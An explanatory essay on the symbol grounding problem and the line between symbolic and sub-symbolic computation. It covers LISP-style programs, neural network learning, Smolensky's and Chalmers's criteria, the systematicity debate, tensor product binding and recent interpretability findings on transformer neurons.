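# Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Computation and the Symbol Grounding Problem

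## Symbols, computation and meaning

The symbol grounding problem is a question in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind about how the symbols inside a computer or a head could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to people observing it. The problem arises even for very small programs.

Suppose a programmer stores two lines in a computer's memory:

```
(IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT)
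(HAS ELEPHANT TRUNK)
```

The programmer then adds one rule: whenever the memory holds (IS-A x y) and (HAS y z), write (HAS x z). A user who wants to know whether Clyde has a trunk types in (HAS CLYDE TRUNK) as a question. The machine finds ELEPHANT in both stored lines, writes (HAS CLYDE TRUNK), matches it to the question, and prints YES. With thousands more lines and a few more rules, the program could answer questions about what elephants eat and how long they live.

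If we now replace every ELEPHANT with APPLE, both in the memory and in whatever the user types, and nothing else already has the label APPLE, the program makes the same comparisons in the same order and prints YES at the same moment. A person reading the memory would now read that apples have trunks, but the program only checks whether one copy of the label matches another, and the copies still match. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the same two labels in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992), and points out that the label inside the hardware is just a pattern of bits and that any other pattern would work equally well.

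Programmers had noticed this problem earlier. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes a test that the AI researcher Drew McDermott proposed in 1976 for programs that stored facts such as "happiness is a state of mind". The programmer replaces the English label STATE-OF-MIND with a machine-generated one, such as G1073, and sees whether they still admire the system. The essay then replaces all the labels, which leaves G1071(G1072,G1073). A reader cannot tell from that line whether the program is about happiness or hamburgers.

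### Shapes and what they stand for

The rules of the elephant program belong to its *syntax* because they apply to items only according to their shape. "Shape" here means anything by which a mechanism can tell one item from another, such as ink marks, holes in a tape or patterns of voltage. When Searle (1980) calls a symbol "formal" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he means only that it can be identified entirely by its shape. *Semantics* concerns what the shapes stand for. That ELEPHANT stands for elephants is a semantic fact about the program, if it is a fact about the program at all, and no step of the program depends on it.

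The following terms come mostly from Chalmers. A *computational token* is the smallest item that a computation manipulates. In the elephant program, these are the separate words in capitals, which LISP programmers call atoms. A *representation* is anything in a system that someone takes to stand for something, and its *referent* is the thing or kind of thing it stands for. The referent of CLYDE is one particular animal, and the referent of ELEPHANT is a whole kind. Representations can also be compound. For example, the line (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT) represents a state of affairs by way of its parts.

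A *symbol* is a computational token that is also a representation, and whose shape is arbitrary with respect to what it represents. ELEPHANT is a symbol because it is indivisible under the program's rules, it stands for elephants, and it looks no more like an elephant than APPLE does. Writers on computing often use the word more loosely, calling the ones and zeros on a computer's tape "symbols" even though these computational tokens need not stand for anything. Chalmers thinks that switching between the two uses causes a good deal of confusion about meaning in machines.

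The last pair of terms concerns where meaning comes from. The word "dog" on a page refers to dogs only because readers of English take it that way. Its meaning is *derived*, because an outside interpreter assigns it. *Intrinsic* meaning is meaning that a symbol has for the system that uses it, whether or not anyone outside interprets it. The usual example is human thought. A person's memory of a dog is about the dog without anyone else assigning it that meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares the symbols in a computer with those in a book, whose meanings derive from the meanings in our heads.

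Searle made the same point with arithmetic. If a user types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer will type "4", but on Searle's account it has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything. Any meaning is in the minds of the people who wrote the program and the people who read the output. The machine is still useful, since an adding machine with only derived meaning adds correctly. Calling something a representation does not settle whether it has intrinsic meaning. Chalmers uses the word for anything an observer interprets as standing for something, and he leaves open whether the meaning is also intrinsic.

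### How a neural network computes

Some programs do not keep a labelled token for each thing they deal with. A *neural network* consists of many simple, connected *units* that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit has an *activation*, a number that is often between 0 and 1. Each connection has a *weight*, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly one unit raises or lowers the activation of the other. Most neural networks run as programs on ordinary computers, so they do not differ from the elephant program in their hardware.

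A unit *j* computes its activation from the activations of the units that feed into it:

$$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of a sending unit *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*. Unit *j* multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds the results, and passes the total through an *activation function* *f*. The simplest *f* is a step function, which outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

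The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network that sorts animals by their features. A simplified version has three input units, for "has hooves", "swims" and "has fangs", and one output unit, for "horse". The connections from the inputs have weights of 0.9, −0.2 and −0.8 respectively, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.65. For an animal that has hooves, swims and has no fangs, the inputs are 1, 1 and 0. Their weighted sum is (0.9 × 1) + (−0.2 × 1) + (−0.8 × 0) = 0.7, which exceeds the threshold, so the "horse" unit turns on. For an animal that has hooves and fangs but does not swim, the sum is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the unit stays off.

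All the units in a network compute more or less the same simple function, so what the network can do depends mainly on its weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* notes. It also depends on how the units are arranged. A network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs cannot do some very easy tasks. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold is θ, then $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each exceed θ, because the output must come on for either input alone. The output must also stay off when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be below 0. But then $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so any weights that meet these conditions will also wrongly turn the output on when both inputs are on.

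Adding *hidden units* between the inputs and the outputs lets the network compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on, and a second comes on when both are. The first connects to the output with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. When one input is on, the output receives 1 and comes on. When both are on, it receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off.

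### How a neural network learns

A large network has too many weights to set by hand. Connecting each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units already takes 10,000 weights. Researchers therefore start with random weights and let a learning rule adjust them.

In *supervised* training someone supplies a set of example inputs, each with the output the network ought to give. For a network without hidden units a simple rule, the delta rule, is enough:

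change in $w_{ij}$ = learning rate × (desired $a_j$ − actual $a_j$) × $a_i$

Suppose the "horse" unit outputs 0 when the animal is a horse, and the learning rate is 0.1. The "has hooves" input was active, so its weight increases by 0.1 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.1. The "has fangs" input was inactive, so its weight does not change. The "horse" unit is now a little more likely to activate for the next hoofed animal. The rule usually needs many passes through the examples because the steps are small.

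Hidden units make this harder, because the examples give a desired activation for the outputs and none for the units in between. The method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described gets round this in two passes. In the forward pass the network computes its output from the input, layer by layer. The procedure then measures the total error *E*, which is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. In the backward pass it works from the output layer down and calculates, for each weight, how much *E* would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

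$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where ε is a small positive number. This is *backpropagation*. It needs an activation function that rises smoothly, since a small change in a weight usually makes no difference at all to a step. A common choice is the S-shaped curve $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns the total of 0.7 in the horse example into an activation of about 0.67.

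An experiment by Rumelhart and colleagues shows what hidden units can learn to do. The researchers drew up two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The trees contain 104 facts, such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship and had to switch on the unit for the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as English or old or related to anyone else. After 1,500 sweeps of training on 100 of the facts, the network got the remaining four right.

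Four cases make a tiny test, but the weights showed how the network managed it. The 24 person units fed into six hidden units. One of the six had learned to distinguish the English from the Italians, another registered a person's generation, and a third registered the branch of the family. The network had, in effect, built a description of each person that no one had given it. It now represented each person as a pattern of activity across all six units, and each unit took part in the patterns for many people. Such a pattern is a *distributed representation*. In a system that uses distributed representations, the items computed on are finer than the items that stand for something, which is roughly what people mean by calling a system *sub-symbolic*. In a *symbolic* system, such as the elephant program, the items computed on are the same items that stand for something.

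*Unsupervised* training uses no desired outputs. Its best-known rule goes back to Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active at once. In a network, the rule strengthens weights between units that are active together, and in some versions weakens the others, so the network gradually groups its inputs by their regularities. The difference between supervised and unsupervised training matters for questions about meaning, because in supervised training a person chooses the examples and decides which answers count as right. In their 2005 review, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi ask, for both kinds of training, how much of a network's sorting comes from the people who build, train and check it.

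### Why the problem arose when it did

Work on neural networks is as old as the electronic computer. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of idealised nerve cells could carry out logical calculations, and by the 1960s Frank Rosenblatt's trainable networks, called perceptrons, had attracted much attention. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* showed that networks without hidden units cannot compute "exclusive or" and some other functions. Minsky and Papert also guessed that no one would find a way to train networks with hidden units. They were wrong, but most funding stopped, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers who worked with symbols dominated the field for over a decade.

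In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, hypothesized that a physical system that manipulates symbols has everything intelligence requires, and that nothing else could be intelligent. Many philosophers and psychologists similarly held that human thinking is the manipulation of symbols. A broader version of that view, the computational theory of mind, still has active defenders. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) states it as the claim that the mind is a computing system, and cites the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language as part of the support for it. If thinking consists of manipulating symbols, then the question of what gives symbols their meaning applies to minds as well as to software.

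In 1980 Searle argued against the claim that a computer could understand language just by running a program. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, even though the story leaves this out, and Schank's program could give the same answer. Some enthusiasts concluded that the program understood the story. Searle replied that a person could follow such a program's rules for Chinese writing and give perfect answers without understanding a word of Chinese. He meant this reply to apply to any program.

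Neural networks came back during this dispute, as backpropagation did what Minsky and Papert had thought impossible. By 1990, when Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem, there were two rival accounts of how a mind might work, and he considered both. He asked how the meaning of a system's symbols can belong to the system itself, and not just to the people who interpret it. He also asked what could give the symbols meaning, other than more meaningless symbols, if the system handles them purely by their shapes.

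## Where the line between symbolic and sub-symbolic computation falls

The elephant program has a label for each animal, and the family-tree network has a pattern of activity for each person, so those two are easy to tell apart. Other systems are harder to classify. A network can have one unit per animal, a LISP label is itself a pattern of bits, and most neural networks run as programs on ordinary computers. Classifying these cases requires exact definitions, and the existing definitions don't all put the line in the same place.

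### What counts as a symbol system

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into structures called expressions, and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Newell and Simon considered such systems familiar, since any general-purpose computer comes close to the definition and LISP comes closer.

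Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organized to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, people included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They compared the hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and they accepted that evidence could refute it. The claim of necessity matters most for neural networks, because if a network became generally intelligent, either the hypothesis would be false or the network would turn out to contain a symbol system.

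Harnad drew on Newell and others for a stricter definition. A symbol system in his sense has all eight of these properties:

1. It has computational tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or holes in a tape.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules apply to tokens purely by shape and never by meaning.
5. Applying the rules consists of combining and recombining tokens.
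6. Some tokens are atomic.
7. Others are composite strings of atomic ones.
8. An interpreter can systematically assign a meaning to the whole system and all its parts, including the rules.

The elephant program counts as symbolic if its rule is stored in memory as a list, in the same form as its facts. Harnad's example of a system that is not symbolic is a thermostat. It turns the furnace on when the temperature drops below 70 degrees and off when it rises above 70. An observer can describe it as following a rule, but no part of it represents that rule explicitly. Harnad takes the distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one from Wittgenstein. A program that stored (IF (BELOW TEMPERATURE 70) (TURN-ON FURNACE)) would follow the rule. Someone could change the 70 to 65, or reuse BELOW in another rule. The thermostat has no separate part for "below" to reuse.

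The requirement that rules be explicit may be too strong. Paul Kube pointed out to Harnad that it seems to exclude some Turing machines, which are idealized theoretical computers, and that it may lead to an infinite regress. If rules must consist of tokens, something has to read them, and that reader works by rules of its own. To end the regress, some rule has to be built into the wiring, as it is in the thermostat. Harnad noted the objection in a footnote but kept his criteria, because he thought weakening any of them would make "symbolic" a loose metaphor.

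By these criteria, neural networks are not symbol systems. Harnad agreed with the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that a network's connections do not separate and recombine according to a systematically interpretable syntax. Whether networks can still perform the functions of symbols is a separate question.

### Smolensky's sub-symbolic hypothesis

Harnad's definition only establishes what networks are not. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described what they are in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He distinguished two kinds of mental activity. A physics student consciously applies newly learned rules step by step, and a symbolic program models this well. An experienced physicist often just sees the answer. Most skilled activity is like that, including perception, fluent speech and practised movement. Researchers had traditionally assumed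 that experts run the same sort of program as beginners, only unconsciously. Smolensky proposed that skill, or what he calls the "intuitive processor", works differently, and his proposal has three parts.

The state of the system at any moment is a vector, a list of numbers with one activation for each unit. Equations determine how the vector changes over time. A typical one, which Smolensky gives in *Cognition* (2012), is

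$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = -a_k + f\left(\sum_j W_{kj}\, a_j\right)$$

Here $W_{kj}$ is the weight from unit *j* to unit *k*, and *f* is the S-shaped curve. The first term pulls the activation towards zero, and the second pushes it towards a value set by the weighted input from the other units. When the two balance, the activation stops changing and $a_k = f(\sum_j W_{kj} a_j)$, which is the formula for a unit in a simple network. The weights hold the system's knowledge, and if the system learns, a second equation governs how they change.

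In Smolensky's proposal, the concepts people consciously use, such as coffee or a verb, have distributed representations. He rejected the simpler idea that each unit stands for one such concept. A symbolic program can work with simple meanings because it can perform almost any operation on its symbols, but a unit can only add up its inputs and pass the result through *f*. If each unit also meant no more than a word does, the network could do little except spread activity between associated words, which is not enough to answer questions or judge grammar.

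Finally, Smolensky claimed that no complete, formal and precise account of the system exists at the *conceptual level*, that is, in terms of the concepts people consciously use for the task. People can still describe the system at that level, but their description will be incomplete, informal or only approximately right. An exact account has to be in terms of units and weights.

Smolensky's example is a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tenses. In conceptual terms, it receives "go" and should produce "went", but no unit in it stands for "go". The units stand for very fine features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" is a large pattern over these features. A grammar book would cover the task with a rule, "add -ed", and a list of exceptions. The network has neither, and uses one set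 of weights for both "walk" and "go". The grammar book's account may still predict the output well for many verbs, but Smolensky argues that it will not predict it exactly for all of them, because the network works on sounds and weights.

The units in this example stand for something, since roundedness is a real property of vowels. For Smolensky, then, "sub-symbolic" means that the units stand for something finer than the concepts people use to think about the task.

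### Chalmers's criterion

Chalmers offered a more general test in 1992. In a symbolic system, the computational level is the same as the representational level, so the atomic items it computes on are also its basic representations. In a sub-symbolic system, the computational level is below the representational level.

Chalmers is stricter than Smolensky about units, which he says carry no meaning by themselves. Taken literally, his criterion gives a definite answer only once we specify which representations we mean, and this makes the past-tense network awkward to classify. If we interpret the network as representing words, its computation happens at a lower level than its representations. But if we interpret it as representing features of sound, its input units are representations, and the two levels coincide.

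Chalmers illustrates the difference by swapping representations. Replacing the label ELEPHANT with APPLE, or swapping ELEPHANT and DOG everywhere, makes no difference to the elephant program. But he says that swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" in a network with distributed representations will stop it from working properly. To see why, suppose that four units represent four animals, and that an output unit should come on for animals heavier than a person. Its weights from the four units are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and its threshold is 0.5.

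| Animal | Pattern | Weighted sum | "Heavier than a person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | on |
| Horse | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | on |
| Dog | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −1 | off |
| Wolf | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 | off |

Each animal has two active units, and each unit is active for two animals. Swapping the patterns for the elephant and the dog gives the elephant the pattern (0, 1, 1, 0) and a weighted sum of −1. The network then classifies elephants as light and dogs as heavy.

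This may seem an unfair comparison. In the LISP program we changed the labels in the stored facts too, and a network stores its facts in its weights, so we should be allowed to change those as well. Suppose the new weights are $w_1$ to $w_4$ and the new threshold is θ. The unit must come on for the elephant's new pattern and for the horse, and stay off for the dog's new pattern and for the wolf:

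$$w_2 + w_3 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_4 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta, \qquad w_3 + w_4 \le \theta$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four weights must sum to more than 2θ, but adding the last two shows that the sum cannot exceed 2θ. So no choice of weights works, and any change that corrects the output for the elephant and the dog will make it wrong for the horse or the wolf. The LISP program avoids this problem because its facts about horses do not contain the labels ELEPHANT or DOG. Hidden units between the patterns and the output would make the new arrangement possible, as they do for "exclusive or", but the network would then have to learn its task again.

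The example shows that the network relies on how its patterns overlap. This is weaker than Chalmers's conclusion that the specific pattern within a representation makes it represent what it does. Suppose we swap the first and third units in all four patterns, along with their weights. The elephant again gets the dog's old pattern, (0, 1, 1, 0), but this time every answer is correct, so nothing about those two active units suits elephants in particular. The elephant still shares one active unit with the horse, one with the dog and none with the wolf, and the network gives wrong answers only if these overlaps change. A LISP program can't rely on overlaps between its labels because they have none.

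### Three hard cases

Suppose a network has one unit per concept, so that the four animals have the patterns (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. If we swap the units for the elephant and the dog, we can exchange the two weights from those units and everything works as before, with the horse and the wolf unaffected. Each unit is an atomic item that stands for one animal and could have stood for any other. Chalmers therefore classes such networks, called *localist*, as symbolic. The horse detector, with its units for hooves, swimming and fangs, is symbolic for the same reason. Harnad would not call it a symbol system, though, because it has no composite strings or explicit rules.

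The family-tree network is partly symbolic and partly sub-symbolic. It represents each person first with one input unit, which is symbolic, and then with a pattern over six hidden units, which is sub-symbolic. But one of the six hidden units distinguishes the English from the Italians, so that unit comes close to representing nationality by itself. It makes more sense to apply the criterion to one layer and one kind of concept at a time than to a whole network.

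*The bits beneath a LISP atom.* A computer might store ELEPHANT as a string of eight bits. Chalmers argues that this does not make a LISP program sub-symbolic, even though the bits are finer than the representation, because the program always handles all eight as one chunk. No single bit has its own effect on what the program does with elephants. Flipping one bit produces another label, which the program does not treat as something rather like an elephant. In the four-unit network, by contrast, turning off the elephant's second unit leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), and the network still correctly answers "heavy". Smolensky draws attention to the same property of vectors. Some are close together and others far apart, and which ones are close largely determines how a network generalizes.

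A digital computer simulating a neural network manipulates symbols at every step, but whether the computation counts as symbolic depends on what those symbols stand for. Smolensky points out that in a program simulating a network for concepts such as coffee and cream, the symbols refer to things like "the fifth activation value", and none refers to cream. The program is therefore symbolic with respect to units and weights, and sub-symbolic with respect to the concepts the network is about. This is true whether the network is written as a diagram or as lines of code.

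Likewise, an engineer could build a LISP machine out of artificial neurons, and its atoms would still be both what it computes on and what it represents with. Each kind of machine can therefore simulate the other without erasing the distinction, which concerns how computation relates to meaning, not what the machine is made of. Harnad compares this to silicon. Computers are made of silicon and can simulate it, but its properties are still not those of computation. He was less sure of the consequences than Smolensky, and wrote in another footnote that if a simulated network can do everything a real one can, then a neural network model is just a special kind of symbolic model. That does not follow by Chalmers's criterion, because the simulating program's symbols have the wrong referents.

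### Do networks merely implement symbolic programs?

A more serious objection is that units, even if they are not symbols, do not matter to the study of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that neural networks are most tenable as a theory of how the brain might implement a symbolic system. On that view, units and weights are to thought what transistors are to a LISP program. An engineer needs to know about the transistors, but someone who wants to know what the program does can ignore them.

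Fodor and Pylyshyn supported this by examining the advantages that people claimed for networks, including speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, and people recognize a word in well under a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. A conventional program might need many thousands. Supporters of networks concluded that the brain cannot work like a conventional computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn tested such arguments by asking whether the supposed difference also applies to an ordinary computer's hardware. The VAX, a common computer of the time, ran most programs one step at a time, yet electrical activity was going on throughout the machine at any instant. The speed of a process and how much of its underlying activity happens at once are facts about the implementation. They also gave a similar answer to the claim that networks survive damage better. A symbolic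 computer can withstand damage too if its memory spreads each item over a wide area.

These replies deal with speed and damage, but they do not address Smolensky's claim about exactness, on which his own answer depends. Smolensky said that if the objection were right, his research programme would have suffered "a genuine defeat". But when one program implements another, the higher-level program predicts the behaviour exactly. A LISP programmer can ignore the transistors because the LISP code already determines what will happen. If no exact account exists at the conceptual level, the network has no higher-level program to implement. Smolensky compares the relation between symbolic and sub-symbolic models to that between classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is very useful and often nearly right, but the accurate account is at the lower level.

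This answer clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle it. Smolensky said openly that he was formulating a hypothesis, not defending it, as John McCarthy (1987) noted in a draft commentary, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*. McCarthy found a sub-symbolic level plausible enough to explore, but was himself working on the opposite conjecture, that even creativity can be programmed with symbols. Chalmers makes the question part of his definition, under which a system is truly sub-symbolic only if nobody can redescribe it as performing symbolic computation at a higher level. To classify a network, one therefore has to look beyond its wiring, search for a higher-level symbolic description, and see how well it fits.

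McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, carried out a search of this kind in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They took the vectors that language models (networks trained to predict text) form when they process sentences, logic, code and arithmetic, and fitted a formula that builds similar vectors from discrete items and their positions. The formula fit well enough that they could edit a model's vectors and predict the result. After one edit, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Across tasks, edits to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had the predicted effect with an average accuracy of 0.903.

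McCoy and colleagues take the remaining errors as evidence that the symbolic structure in the model is only approximate. The errors alone do not show this, since another symbolic formula might have fitted better. Stronger evidence comes from a separate network that they trained to reconstruct a sentence from the vector the model forms at the final full stop. Its accuracy was 0.71 on the model's own vectors and 0.96 on the formula's versions of them. The network had learned only from the model's vectors, so the structure it relied on must have been in them, in a less exact form than in the formula's versions. This is roughly what Smolensky predicted in 1988, and it partly supports both sides. Symbolic structure plays a real part in how these models compute, which is more than many supporters of neural networks expected, but the symbolic account is not exact, as it would be if the networks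 merely implemented symbolic computation.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) distinguishes the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it, and a search for symbols in a language model can concern either one. Language models learn from text and code, which are themselves symbolic systems, so a symbolic theory may correctly describe the problem even if the procedure is sub-symbolic.

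### Where a transformer falls

Most language models of the 2020s are *transformers*. A transformer receives text as tokens, each identified by an arbitrary number, much like a LISP atom. If you swapped two tokens' numbers everywhere, nothing else would change. But the model first looks up a vector for each number, and from then on it computes on vectors. In each layer, an *attention* step moves information between positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP (for "multilayer perceptron") processes the vector at each position. Researchers call the MLP's hidden units neurons. By Chalmers's criterion, the classification of a transformer as symbolic or sub-symbolic depends on whether single neurons stand for concepts or concepts are *directions*, meaning particular mixtures of activity across many neurons.

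A layer can represent many more concepts as directions than it has units. Suppose two units have to represent three concepts, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, the network multiplies the current activations by that concept's numbers and adds the results. When only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, so A is easy to identify. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each give only about 0.5. The scheme therefore works well if most concepts are absent most of the time. Researchers call it *superposition*, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of one of Anthropic's Claude models, classes it as a kind of distributed representation.

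In the example, all three concepts affect the first unit. Neurons in trained networks often respond to several concepts in this way. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how one neuron may respond to city names, date formats and pieces of computer code. Such mixed neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition, which remains a hypothesis for large language models according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

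Several studies from 2026 found that single neurons carry more information than this picture suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they fixed all but about 200 MLP neurons at their average activation, the model's preference for the right verb form barely changed. They also asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Suppressing a small group of neurons associated with Texas made it name the capital of another state. For most of their 50 questions, adjusting one particular neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

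Earlier work missed some of this because it examined the vector that comes out of the MLP instead of the activations inside it. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the activations. They attribute this to the activation function inside the MLP, which applies to each neuron separately and so encourages the model to align concepts with individual neurons. The output vector has no such step, so its individual numbers have no special importance, and concepts there are more naturally directions.

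It is unclear how much of a model works through small groups of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same family of model for small groups that recur across millions of passages. One group of six neurons makes the model favour words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, but removing all of them greatly changes the predictions. Across ordinary text, however, such groups accounted for even one layer's contribution in only 10.3% of the passages tested. The search may have missed small groups in some of the other passages.

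A *transcoder* is a substitute for an MLP, trained to do the same job with only a few features active at a time, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that how closely these features match single neurons varies with depth. In the late layers of the models they examined, over half of all feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron, while in the early layers almost none did. Even the matching neurons stood for one thing only when strongly active, and at lower activations they responded to a mixture. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase about three times in four, and the best single neuron almost never did.

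On this evidence, transformers are mostly sub-symbolic. Most of what researchers can identify in them seems to depend on several neurons together, and the best symbolic description so far is close but inexact. But some neurons in the later layers come close to representing one concept each, which Chalmers counts as symbolic, so a single model can represent one concept symbolically and another sub-symbolically.

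## Whether sub-symbolic systems can do the work of symbols

Symbols are useful largely because a program can reuse them. In the elephant program, the label ELEPHANT can appear in a thousand facts, and one rule covers them all. The best-known argument that networks cannot match this is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper, which also treated networks as a theory of how brains might implement symbols.

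### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They call this property *systematicity*. Not every ability has it. A tourist who has memorized separate phrases from a phrase book may be able to ask where the station is but unable to say anything else about a station. Native speakers' command of their language is systematic, and according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, so is thought.

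The sentence "John loves Mary" has "John", "loves" and "Mary" as parts, or *constituents*, and "Mary loves John" has the same parts in a different arrangement. If thoughts are built this way too, that would explain why anyone who can think one can also think the other. The mind's processes must also respond to the arrangement. For example, a symbolic program needs only one rule to infer "P" from "P and Q", which is to copy whatever is to the left of "and". The rule works for any P and Q, however long they are.

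Fodor and Pylyshyn then argue that networks have nothing like this. Suppose a network has a unit for "A and B" with a connection to a unit for "A", so that turning on the first turns on the second. The inference is correct, but the unit for "A and B" is only connected to the unit for "A" and does not contain it, so the same network could easily lack a connection from "C and D" to "C". Using several units at once doesn't help. If the units for John, loving and Mary all turn on for "John loves Mary", the same three turn on for "Mary loves John". A designer could add one unit for "John as subject" and another for "John as object", but these have nothing in common except the word "John" in their labels, so a network could have one without the other.

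Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build a network whose states have constituents and whose processes respond to how those constituents are arranged, but they say it would merely implement a symbol system. They conclude that networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by implementing symbols.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* sorts the replies into two main kinds. Some critics built specialized networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought possible, and others argued that people are less systematic than they claimed. Some evidence supports the second reply, such as the finding that both people and language models judge an argument's validity less accurately when the right answer conflicts with what they know about the world. But this only shows that people are imperfect at formal logic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's first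 premise requires much less than perfect logic, and it would be very odd to meet someone who understood "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs".

The explanation is easier to attack, because symbols alone don't make a system systematic. A programmer could write a LISP program that accepts (LOVES JOHN MARY) and rejects (LOVES MARY JOHN). The program would have constituents but still be as patchy as the phrase book. To make it systematic, the programmer would also have to make its rules general.

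### Binding words to roles

Smolensky thought that a network could have constituents without implementing a symbol system. In 1990 he published a method, the *tensor product representation*, for giving a pattern of activity constituents without reserving a unit or group of units for any of them.

To illustrate the difficulty with small vectors, let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). The obvious way to represent both is to add the vectors, which gives (4, 3) in either order. The sum therefore shows who is involved but not who loves whom. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

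Smolensky's method gives a vector to each position in the structure as well as to each thing that can occupy it. The positions are *roles* and their occupants are *fillers*. Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one be (0.8, −0.6). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗, and here it produces a grid of four numbers:

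$$\text{John} \otimes \text{lover} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \times 0.6 & 1 \times 0.8 \\ 2 \times 0.6 & 2 \times 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{Mary} \otimes \text{loved} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \times 0.8 & 3 \times (-0.6) \\ 1 \times 0.8 & 1 \times (-0.6) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -1.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the two grids gives the representation of "John loves Mary":

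$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A network can hold this in four units with activations of 3, −1, 2 and 1. To find who the lover is, we multiply each row by the lover role and add the products. The first row gives (3 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.8) = 1, and the second gives (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. Multiplying by the loved role instead gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

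John comes back unchanged because multiplying the lover role by itself, number by number, and adding the products gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Mary drops out because multiplying the lover role by the loved role in the same way gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

For "Mary loves John" we use the same four vectors and bind them the other way round:

$$\text{Mary} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{John} \otimes \text{loved} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 1.8 \\ 2.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

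Every number differs from its counterpart in the first grid, and looking up the lover now gives (3, 1), which stands for Mary. A system that can form the first pattern this way can also form the second.

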